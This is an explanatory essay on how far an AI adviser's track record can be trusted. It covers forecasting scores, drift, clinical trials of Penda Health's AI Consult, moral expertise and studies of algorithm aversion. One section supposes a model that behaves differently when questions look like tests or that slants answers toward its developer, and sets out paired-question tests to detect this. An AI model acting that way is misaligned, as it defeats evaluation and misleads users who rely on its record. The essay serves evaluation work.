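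The pattern of hits and misses is more informative than the count. Forecasters did well on test scores, where they had a trend to extend, and Epoch AI suspects that the Cybench miss came partly from people who didn't extend it. Forecasters did badly on a mathematical breakthrough, where there was no trend to follow. They may also have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. In February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, according to a Forecasting Research Institute summary that Good Judgment disputes. In July, the institute found that AI and the superforecasters were likely at parity. So the method probably fails on AI breakthroughs, but there is little evidence that it fails on AI in general.

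Telling an AI forecaster to adopt the outlook of people who expect very fast progress is a quick fix that hasn't worked. When Astral Codex Ten asked about it, experts at the institute replied that the forecaster raises every AI-related estimate without working through the consequences.

Relying instead on forecasters who did foresee the progress creates the opposite problem. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published a description of the world up to 2026. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions held up, including chatbots that develop into agents and the size of the largest training run. Most of the political and cultural ones did not, including a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. In *AI 2027*, China likewise centralises its AI companies by mid-2026, but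 in reality they still compete with one another. Extending a steep trend line works for predicting computing power but not political decisions. Kokotajlo's record is therefore relevant if the importer wants to know when AI will be able to handle her customs paperwork, but the superforecasters' record is probably a better guide to when her government will allow it.

### Events with a chance below 1%

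Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize forecasts of human extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such forecasts lack a reference class, and that a forecaster can exaggerate small risks enormously without any visible effect on the score.

To show this, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They find that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead with the log score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration in practice.

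Those numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. G's floor, $\varepsilon$, is 0.01 here. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage $g$ is about $\varepsilon^2/4$ on the log score and $\varepsilon^3/3$ on the Brier score. The earlier formula for telling two forecasters apart, $n = (2.8\,s/g)^2$, applies with 1.645 in place of 2.8, because F only needs a 95% chance of finishing ahead. When the questions differ, $s^2$ is about 0.5 for the log score and 0.08 for the Brier score, almost all from luck in who got the easier questions. When F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical except on the 1% of questions below the floor, and $s^2$ falls to about $\varepsilon^2/4$ for the log score and $\varepsilon^4/3$ for the Brier score.

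| | Different questions | Same questions | Of which below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier score | 2 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |

(The first column is larger than the essay's figures because the essay gives only orders of magnitude and leaves out the constants.)

If F and G answer the same questions, the test needs only around 100,000, but they agree on 99% of those, which therefore don't help to tell them apart. A tester who asked only about events that F puts below 1% would need about 1,000 questions. The true chances of those events average 0.5%, so about five would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply at least ten. To detect the difference with a conventional significance test 80% of the time, she would need about 3,000 questions. That is a lot for a human forecaster, but an AI system can answer them in an afternoon. The tester would still have to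 wait for the outcomes.

A record can expose someone who habitually exaggerates small risks, if the risks aren't too small. With the log score, this takes about $11/\varepsilon$ questions below a floor of $\varepsilon$. That means 11,000 questions for a floor of 1 in 1,000 and 11 million for a floor of 1 in a million.

The essay also compares two forecasters, one who gives AI extinction a 1% chance and one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance. If they disagreed this much about 300 separate risks and none of them happened, the record would favour the second forecaster by a factor of 20. But it would barely help to tell whether the true figure was one in a million or one in 100,000. By the rule of three, it takes three million cases without a disaster to lower the upper limit on the risk to one in a million. Nobody has even 300 separate risks comparable to extinction by AI, and if AI did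 cause extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The arithmetic therefore removes the statistical objection for risks near 1%, but not the reference-class objection that the other risks may not be comparable to this one.

Underestimates, by contrast, look good until the event happens. In 1997 Tetlock's proliferation specialists gave an average 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. There was no war, so the specialists have the better record. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a war before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. After decades without a disaster, whoever gave the lowest probability has the best score, whether or not that probability was well founded.

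AI as Normal Technology argues that this asymmetry pushes forecasters towards high estimates, especially under the log score. Part of that push is justified. If a forecaster thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she should state the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure.

Defenders of extinction forecasts reply that people who decline to give a number still make a forecast when they call the risk "negligible". Readers will interpret that word differently, and nobody can score it. Defenders also think numbers are useful even without a clear reference class. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had few close precedents, but the Metaculus crowd raised its probability from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion began, while some commentators were still ruling it out. Finally, defenders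 propose judging people on nearer-term questions about AI, because they think someone who is repeatedly surprised by its progress deserves less trust when dismissing its risks.

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at 1 in a million, but says she would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down a national power grid for a day. To be consistent, she must give that attack at most a 1 in 1,000 chance, since otherwise her present figure would have to be higher. Forecasts of such attacks can be scored. If one happens, she has made a serious error. A worried forecaster who gave the attack an 80% chance has also made an error if years pass without one. This method tests the steps that someone thinks lead to the disaster, but it can't test the last step, from a crippled grid to extinction, and much of the disagreement is about that step.

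### When the system or the world changes

A record can also lose its relevance if the model changes, even when the questions stay the same. The importer's supplier may replace the model behind its service in March and keep advertising the score from February. That score measures the old model's accuracy, and a newer model isn't always more accurate.

*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) tested versions of the same financial forecasting models trained on data up to successive years. For each month to be forecast, it compared the version trained just before that month with the next three versions, whose training data ran later. In the US tests, the later versions typically did worse, even though they had the benefit of hindsight. Each version was trained independently, so replacing one with another changed more than the amount of data. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether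 extra data helps, but it fairly represents what a customer gets in an update.

Even if a model stays the same, the world may change until it no longer resembles the data the model learned from. Engineers call this drift. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from people's web searches. Its estimates had closely matched official figures, but in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated flu-related doctor visits at about twice the level US health authorities recorded. Both people's search habits and Google's search engine had changed.

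A model's track record may also fail to carry over to a new place. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with at least 76% in Epic's own figures. Epic's figures could have been accurate for other hospitals and still have misled Michigan's doctors.

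People discovered both failures because someone kept comparing predictions with outcomes. The importer can do the same by scoring the latest 50 or 100 forecasts separately from the rest. A sample that small will miss a slight decline in accuracy, for the same reasons that two good forecasters are hard to tell apart, but it should reveal a collapse.

### Behaviour that differs under test

Scoring recent forecasts helps only if the system treats scored questions like all the others, and it might not. Benchmark questions have a recognisable style, so a developer could give them more computing time than it gives paying customers' questions. A model might also have learned to answer differently when a question looks like a test. Or the difference might appear only in rare cases, such as when the answer affects the developer's profits.

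An ordinary record is very unlikely to reveal that last possibility. If a system gives slanted answers on 1 question in 1,000, a record of 500 questions has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If it does contain one, a single odd forecast will look like a normal mistake. A prospective record doesn't help, because even when nobody knows the answers in advance, the testers may not ask the questions that get slanted answers.

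Forethought proposes testing for the difference with pairs of questions that are alike except for who has something at stake. The evaluator checks whether the AI becomes more evasive or relies on different sources. For a forecasting system, she could ask whether a regulator will fine the system's developer this year, and then ask the same about several rivals. The answers may differ because the developer really is in less trouble. But if the developer's own cases turn out worse than forecast over many such pairs, and the rivals' cases don't, the system is biased in the developer's favor. The importer can reduce the risk more easily by putting her real questions in the same form as the scored ones and leaving out how much depends on the answer.

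### How much credit should a new version inherit?

When the supplier replaces its model, the importer can use a method statisticians call partial pooling. The earlier versions' results set the starting estimate of the new version's reliability, and the new version's own results gradually replace it. Ignoring the earlier record would waste evidence, since versions from one developer usually share methods and data. But if she carried that record over in full, she could go on trusting a bad update for a long time.

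Let $\mu$ be the average lead of the earlier versions over the importer in Brier points, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true lead from one version to the next. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the lead from question to question, as before. After $n$ questions on which the new version has led by an average of $\bar{x}$, the estimate of its true lead is

$$w\,\bar{x} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{n}{n + s^2/\tau^2}.$$

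Suppose the earlier versions led by 0.06 on average over 1,000 questions, with $\tau = 0.02$ and $s = 0.16$. Then $s^2/\tau^2$ is 64. The new version does no better than the importer, so $\bar{x}$ is zero.

| Questions scored on new version | Estimated lead with partial pooling | If she treats it as the old adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.055 |
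| 500 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The old record counts as 64 questions when she judges the new version. Whether the earlier versions answered 1,000 questions or 100,000 hardly matters, because a longer record measures them more precisely but doesn't make the next version more like them. Having more earlier versions does help. If she has to estimate $\mu$ from only four, the old record counts as about 51 questions instead of 64, and her estimate of $\tau$ will be rough. She should also use a larger $\tau$ for a complete rebuild of the system than for a routine update.

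The same formula works for new kinds of question, with fields in place of versions. If a system's lead varies a lot from field to field, say with $\tau = 0.08$, its entire record elsewhere is only as informative as four questions in the new field. The importer can estimate that spread if the system has been scored in a dozen fields and the new one resembles them. If the new question differs from the others as much as extinction differs from elections, she can't know whether the spread she measured applies.

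## What record can advice have when the alternatives are never tried?

If the tile importer orders early and Smith loses, she can work out that waiting would have saved her £8,000 and that she would have paid no tariff, because her order had no effect on the election. Most advice is harder to check. Suppose an AI advises her to raise her prices by 5%, and her profit then rises by 3%. She never sees the profit she would have made at the old prices, so she can't tell whether the advice helped.

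People usually guess what would have happened without the advice. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits an AI tool that double-checks her work, and says she would have missed the sign on any other day. She may well be right, but nobody saw the same visit without the tool.

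People also ignore advice or follow only half of it, so the result is partly their own doing. And if many people follow the same advice, it can worsen the outcome it was meant to improve. An AI that tells one importer a port will be quiet in October saves her a week, but if it tells every importer, their shipments all arrive at once and the port jams.

### Trials of having the advice

In a randomised trial, a comparison group shows what happens without the adviser. Chance decides who gets the adviser, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. Penda Health, which runs the clinics where Njeri's tool is used, has taken part in two such studies. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can then overrule.

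*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study, which OpenAI paid for and helped to analyse. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Outside doctors then rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the second, a trial whose main outcome was whether treatment failed within 14 days.

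| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Doctors' ratings of the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.7 times as high with the tool |
| Patients who did badly, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after eight days | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure |

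Both studies found better care on paper but no clear benefit to patients. In the 2026 trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. But the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the result changed direction with the adjustment, it is weak support for a benefit. A large benefit is unlikely, since Agweyu and colleagues put the effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

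The trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. If the tool cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 22,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Agweyu and colleagues cite a figure of over 100,000 patients for detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

The measures also have flaws. Doctors rated the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. Patients' reports, on the other hand, can understate the tool's benefit. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who got an inappropriate medicine went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Patients seem to like leaving with the medicine they came for, so a tool that reduces needless antibiotic prescriptions could look worse on that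 measure even though it improves care.

Both studies tested the effect of having the advice, whether or not clinicians followed it. During the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance. Managers then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, and the drop grew to 13%. The 2026 trial used no such pressure. A panel that reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but clinicians had followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

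Researchers can sometimes use a trial to calculate the value of following advice. If advice changes what 40% of users do, and helps in no other way, an average gain of £200 across all users means an average gain of £500 among those whose decisions it changed. But AI Consult probably helped in other ways too. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, so they were apparently learning from it and doing better before it gave any warning.

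Business advice has had at least one good trial. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. After five months the adviser had made no detectable difference on average. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with it, and struggling ones did about 8% worse. Judging from the chat logs, the struggling entrepreneurs seem to have asked about harder problems. The importer would want to know which group she belongs to before finding the average reassuring.

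### Reusing old decisions

Trials are slow, but anyone with records of choices made at random can test new advice on them. Suppose the importer has 1,000 past shipments for which her freight agent flipped a coin to choose between a northern and a southern port. For each shipment, she gives the AI only what the agent knew at the time and asks it to pick a port. The AI's choice will match the coin flip about 500 times. Because the coin was random, those shipments are a fair sample of all 1,000, and they show what happens when someone follows the AI's advice. If 460 of the 500 arrived on time, following the AI would have brought in about 92% of all shipments on time. If 430 of the other 500 did, doing the opposite would have brought in about 86%. The margin of error on that six-point gap is about four points.

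The general version, the inverse-propensity estimate, also handles choices that weren't 50–50:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]}{p_i}\,y_i$$

Here $x_i$ is what the agent knew about shipment $i$, $a_i$ is the port he used, $\pi(x_i)$ is the port the AI recommends and $y_i$ is the result (1 for on time, 0 for late). The bracket is 1 when the two ports match and 0 otherwise. The propensity $p_i$ is the agent's chance of choosing the port he did. With a coin it is always 0.5, so each match counts double, and $460 \times 2 / 1{,}000$ gives the 92% again. A port the agent chose only a fifth of the time appears in the record a fifth as often as it would if he had always chosen it, so each match there counts five times.

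That correction relies on very few cases when the agent rarely chose what the AI recommends. If he used the southern port for only 5% of shipments, and the AI recommends it for 400, the record holds only about 20 matches, each of which has to count 20 times. If he never used it, the record provides no way to evaluate that advice. Matches are also rare when the advice is a long plan. If the agent made ten decisions in a row by coin flip, only one sequence in 1,024 would match the plan throughout.

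Unrecorded reasons for the agent's choices do more damage, because the margin of error doesn't account for them. If the agent sent goods north whenever he heard rumours of a strike in the south, and never wrote the rumours down, the southern port will look more punctual than it is. As in any backtest, the AI can also benefit from hindsight if its training data mentioned the strike.

It would be easy to make this mistake with Penda's records. In the 2025 study, the tool also ran silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, so Penda knows what it would have told them. Across the study, doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended with an unresolved red warning about the diagnosis, and in 21% of those that ended green. The warnings evidently track something real. But visits weren't randomly assigned to end green. Those that did may have involved easier patients or better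 clinicians, so the gap doesn't measure what heeding a warning would achieve.

### Turning advice into forecasts

Instead of recommending early ordering, the AI could give the importer conditional forecasts of how likely she is to make a profit this year if she orders early and if she waits. Only the forecast for the option she chooses can be scored. Over many decisions, the scores add up to a track record, but it covers only the options people took.

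That leaves some errors undetected if she always follows the AI's recommendations. An AI that wrongly rates rail freight as unreliable will always recommend sea freight. Its forecasts for sea freight may be excellent, but she'll never learn whether its forecasts for rail are accurate. She could catch the error by occasionally choosing between the two at random when little is at stake.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may be useless as advice. Suppose Smith's party fields a strong candidate, with a 20% chance of winning, in half of elections, and a weak one, with a 2% chance, in the other half. The importer watches the polls and orders early in 90% of the strong years and 10% of the weak ones. A tariff will follow about 18% of her early orders and 4% of her late ones. Both figures correctly answer the question "How likely is a tariff if she orders early (or late)?" But anyone who took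 them as advice would wrongly conclude that ordering late helps prevent tariffs.

To get the causal answer, a forecaster has to hold the polls fixed. In strong years the chance of a tariff is 20% whatever she does, and in weak years it is 2%, so the average is 11% either way. In symbols, where $z$ stands for the state of the polls and "do" means that someone sets $X$ from outside:

$$P(Y \mid \text{do } X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z).$$

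This works only if $z$ covers everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a human forecaster about but manageable for an AI. At least one forecasting company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

AI systems may not yet be good enough at the conditional forecasts this would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, seemingly because they didn't fully parse the condition. Experts there think AIs are still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and expect gradual improvement. So a good score on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how far the importer should trust an AI's conditional forecasts.

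The institute is also trying to measure causal forecasting directly, using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, such as whether two countries sign a treaty, and replay from that point many times. A thousand replays with the treaty and a thousand without would show its effect on the chance of war to within about four percentage points. The researcher could then score an AI's forecast of that effect. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, so the scores won't carry over. The institute hopes that the gap between an AI's scores on ordinary and causal forecasts is similar in both, which is plausible but untested.

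### When no result settles the question

The importer can check a prediction about whether a shipment will arrive on time by waiting to see if it does. But she might also ask whether it is wrong to keep buying from a factory that underpays its workers, and she can't check that answer against any later event.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, their qualifications, signs of bias and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. He argues that even a novice who can't follow a claim when it is made may be able to check it later. For example, only an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on that date.

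Goldman's other sources of evidence look weaker when the expert is an AI. A novice can sometimes tell who is winning an argument without understanding it, by noticing which side has answers to the other's objections, but a language model can produce fluent answers for either side. Goldman also points out that a second expert's agreement adds little evidence if that expert would have endorsed whatever the first one said. Models trained on much the same text come close to doing this.

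No observable event seems to show whether moral advice was correct. In what Michael Cholbi (2007) calls the credentials problem, people who need moral advice don't know enough to tell whether it is correct, so they can't identify a moral expert even if one exists. Sarah McGrath (2011) points out that anyone can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see if it rains, whereas people can check a moral adviser only against other moral judgements.

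Easy moral questions can rule out the worst advisers but can't help anyone choose among the rest. An adviser who approves of torturing people for fun has failed, and no theory is needed to see it, but nearly every adviser passes that test. Karen Jones (1999) gives a better example in Peter, who is good at spotting racism but poor at spotting sexism, and who learns to rely on the judgement of women he lives with. People like Peter can often see that a judgement was right once someone has explained it, even if they couldn't have made it themselves. But checking advice this way treats being persuaded as evidence of truth, which is risky with a highly persuasive adviser.

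Part of the importer's question is whether the factory would raise wages or sack people if she left. That is a checkable matter of fact, and an AI can have a track record on such questions. If most of her doubt is about the facts, the credentials problem matters less than it first appears. It still applies in full to how she should weigh the workers' interests against her own.

### Learning which arguments work

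In *Project ideas*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden proposes finding out which ways of reasoning lead to the truth on questions where people can check the answers, then using them on questions where people can't. His later essay for Forethought develops this idea for forecasting. Researchers would tell different AI systems to reason in different ways about questions that resolve within one to twelve months, confirm that the systems did so, and see which methods worked best. They would then use those methods for longer-range forecasts, where results come too late to learn from, and perhaps for philosophy.

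Finnveden wants the lessons to be understandable to people. A lesson like "arguments from analogy tend to do badly" could apply to a new subject, but a 100,000-word prompt that happens to get good scores probably couldn't, because nobody would know why it worked. He also suggests having a red team make an AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people who take its advice notice. If they don't notice on questions with known answers, they shouldn't expect to notice on questions without them.

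This idea is promising for long-range forecasts but more doubtful for ethics. Even within forecasting, the best method varies by subject. Starting from past frequencies works for coups but apparently not for breakthroughs in AI. Moral philosophers often treat an intuition about a case as evidence in its own right, which has no obvious counterpart in predicting share prices. Lessons about what doesn't work probably apply more widely. If a style of argument persuades people equally well of true and false conclusions, it makes sense to distrust it in every subject.

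### Experts in place of the truth

When no result is available, testers often score an AI by whether it agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) did this for judgements about which AI safety research is worth doing. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first they hardly agreed, and one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. On judgements they felt strongly confident about, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%, so the discussions did more than make the two members of a pair agree with each other.

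Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher judged one clearly better than the other. Other researchers' scores matched these choices about 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models were indistinguishable from guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs would produce a match rate between about 40% and 60%. Even Fable's result is borderline, because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, which makes that range wider.

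A model with perfect judgement might score only about 87% on this test. If two experts judge independently and each picks the better proposal with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 77% then implies that $q$ is about 87%, which is how often a perfect judge would agree with an expert. Fable's 60% would mean that it was right about 64% of the time. These figures assume that the experts make separate mistakes. If they all favour the same fashionable kind of project, they could agree 77% of the time and be right only half the time, and a model with better judgement would score lower for disagreeing with them.

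Filtering out the pairs on which researchers were unsure made the labels more reliable, but those are the choices they would most want advice on. The experts were also not giving their best. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the study's timetable supports that estimate. Misreadings accounted for 17% of the disagreements. More came from different expectations about what experiments would find (23%) or different views of what matters (21%), which more careful reading would not remove.

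The lowest-scoring model agreed with the experts only about 41% of the time, which could still be chance. A model that scored reliably below chance would be tending to pick what the experts rejected, like the forecaster who called every wet day dry, and someone could get better answers by reversing its choices. Such a model might judge badly, judge well by different standards, or answer the wrong question. Baig and colleagues found signs of the last in the models they tested, which gave proposals too much credit for addressing the question that had prompted them. The scores alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

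Another test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that AIs find good research ideas that people miss. It gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst. But these experts again worked in the same fields, so a blind spot common to those fields would have produced the same result.

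Advice about research is easier to check than advice about ethics because someone can often run the experiment. *rTaste* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents each proposed five cheap experiments based on a recent paper. All of the experiments were run, and the researchers compared the results with what the agents had expected. They found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked as its best was better than the one it had written down first.

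## How do people adjust their trust when they see an AI's record?

A good record helps the tile importer only if she responds to it sensibly, and people often don't. In experiments, people have rejected a forecasting model that outperformed them because they had seen it make mistakes, and have been more confident in an AI's answer because it was longer.

For numerical answers, researchers usually measure weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first answer towards the adviser's:

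$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{first answer} - \text{final answer}}{\text{first answer} - \text{advice}}$$

Suppose the importer gives Smith a 30% chance of winning, learns that the AI's forecast is 11%, and changes her answer to 20%. She has moved 10 of the 19 points towards the AI's forecast, giving it a weight of 53%. If the adviser were a random person who knew about as much as she did, she should usually move halfway. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites research showing that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way.

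For yes-or-no advice, researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Suppose the AI inspects 100 pallets and gets 90 right. The importer accepts 72 of the 90 right verdicts and eight of the ten wrong ones. That is 80% of each group, which means she can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones. If a sales pitch persuaded her to accept 90% of each group, she would reject 10% of right advice instead of 20%, but follow 90% of wrong advice instead of 80%. In the 2026 trial at Penda's clinics, clinicians seldom followed red warnings fully, so they must often have rejected right advice, at least in part.

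### After seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people and a statistical model used the same application data to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates. Some people first saw how 15 of the model's predictions compared with the actual ranks, some saw how their own compared, some saw both and others saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

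The model was the better choice, because people's errors were about a fifth larger. But people who had seen both the model's results and the human results were much less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen its results, even when they had seen it do better. This reluctance is called algorithm aversion. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of results and betting against the model. In the largest experiment, where the model's errors were half as large as people's, the correlation was 0.15. Some people in that experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to predict perfectly. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

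Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people in the first experiment to estimate how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. Readers can infer the actual rates from the bonuses.

| What people had seen | Their guess for the model | Their guess for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
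| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who had seen only the model's results judged the model more accurately than people who had seen no results. But they still overestimated their own accuracy, so they wrongly ranked themselves above the model. The importer could make the same mistake if she studied the AI's misses without recording her own.

That doesn't explain why people who saw both sets of results mostly bet on themselves, even though on average they rated the model higher. In the later experiments, participants thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They may have forgiven their own errors because they didn't expect to repeat them.

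### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. They gave everyone in an experiment the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
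|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photo | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |

The differences in the first and third experiments were 0.42 and 0.44 standard deviations, both moderate effects. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the third experiment. On average, the academics expected participants to give the algorithm's advice 14 points less weight than advice from other people, but participants gave it about 12 points more.

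The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm's results. Many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen the model's results preferred it too. When Logg and colleagues reused one of the earlier tasks without showing any results, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. So faith in one's own judgement explains part of the aversion, but it can't explain all of it, because seeing the model's mistakes also made Dietvorst and colleagues' participants more likely to choose a stranger over it.

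People who prefer an algorithm may still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm's answer drew on 314 people's guesses, while the human advice was one person's guess. Participants should have moved nearly all the way towards the algorithm's answer and about halfway towards the person's, but they moved 34% and 24% of the way.

National-security professionals gave less weight to advice than laypeople did, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. Logg and colleagues conclude that this made the professionals' forecasts less accurate than laypeople's when the advice came from an algorithm. But the comparison used only three forecasting questions, and the advice on those had an average Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that experts lose accuracy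 by ignoring algorithms.

Later reviews have tried to explain when each preference appears. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't need personal treatment. The review drew on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its proposal fits the early experiments fairly well, since watching a model make mistakes makes it seem less capable. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They consider this aversion strongly dependent on context and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

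### Advertised and observed accuracy

An AI supplier usually advertises a single figure, such as 90% accuracy, and customers then form their own impression by using the product. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested separately how stated accuracy and observed accuracy affect trust. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their answer. The researchers told some people that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and told others nothing about its accuracy. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. After 20 dates, people saw how many they and the model had got right, and the model's score was always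 80%.

Before seeing the scores, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before they saw the scores, and only 1.4% afterward. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

If the 20 dates were typical, people reacted too strongly to them. A model with 90% accuracy has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20, so a score of 80% is only weak evidence against the advertised figure. But people also had some reason to trust what they had seen, since an advertised figure may have been measured on different kinds of cases, as Michigan's doctors discovered with Epic's sepsis model. Customers may not look for that problem. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people choosing between models often considered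 the amount of training data and the stated accuracy, but less often considered whether the training data was relevant.

In a second experiment with 757 people, Yin and colleagues had the model score either 55% or 100% in the first half. When it scored 100%, people told it was 90% accurate still followed it more than people told it was 60% accurate. When it scored 55%, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. Dismissing a claim of 90% after that score is sensible, because a model that accurate would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 17,000 tries.

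A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied how well the model scored in the first half and then gave everyone identical predictions. People followed the model more if it had scored higher, regardless of whether they had been told its accuracy was 50% or 90%. So these people adjusted their trust in the right direction, unlike many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants.

The way the records were shown probably explains some of the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues showed each numerical prediction beside the true number. Exact hits were rare, so nearly every prediction looked like a mistake. Yin and colleagues showed only the model's total score next to the participant's own. Their exploratory analysis suggests that people trusted the model more if it had beaten them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Neither team compared the two formats directly, and the tasks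 differed in other ways.

### Generalising from a few answers

People often judge a language model from a few answers rather than from an overall score. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Each person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

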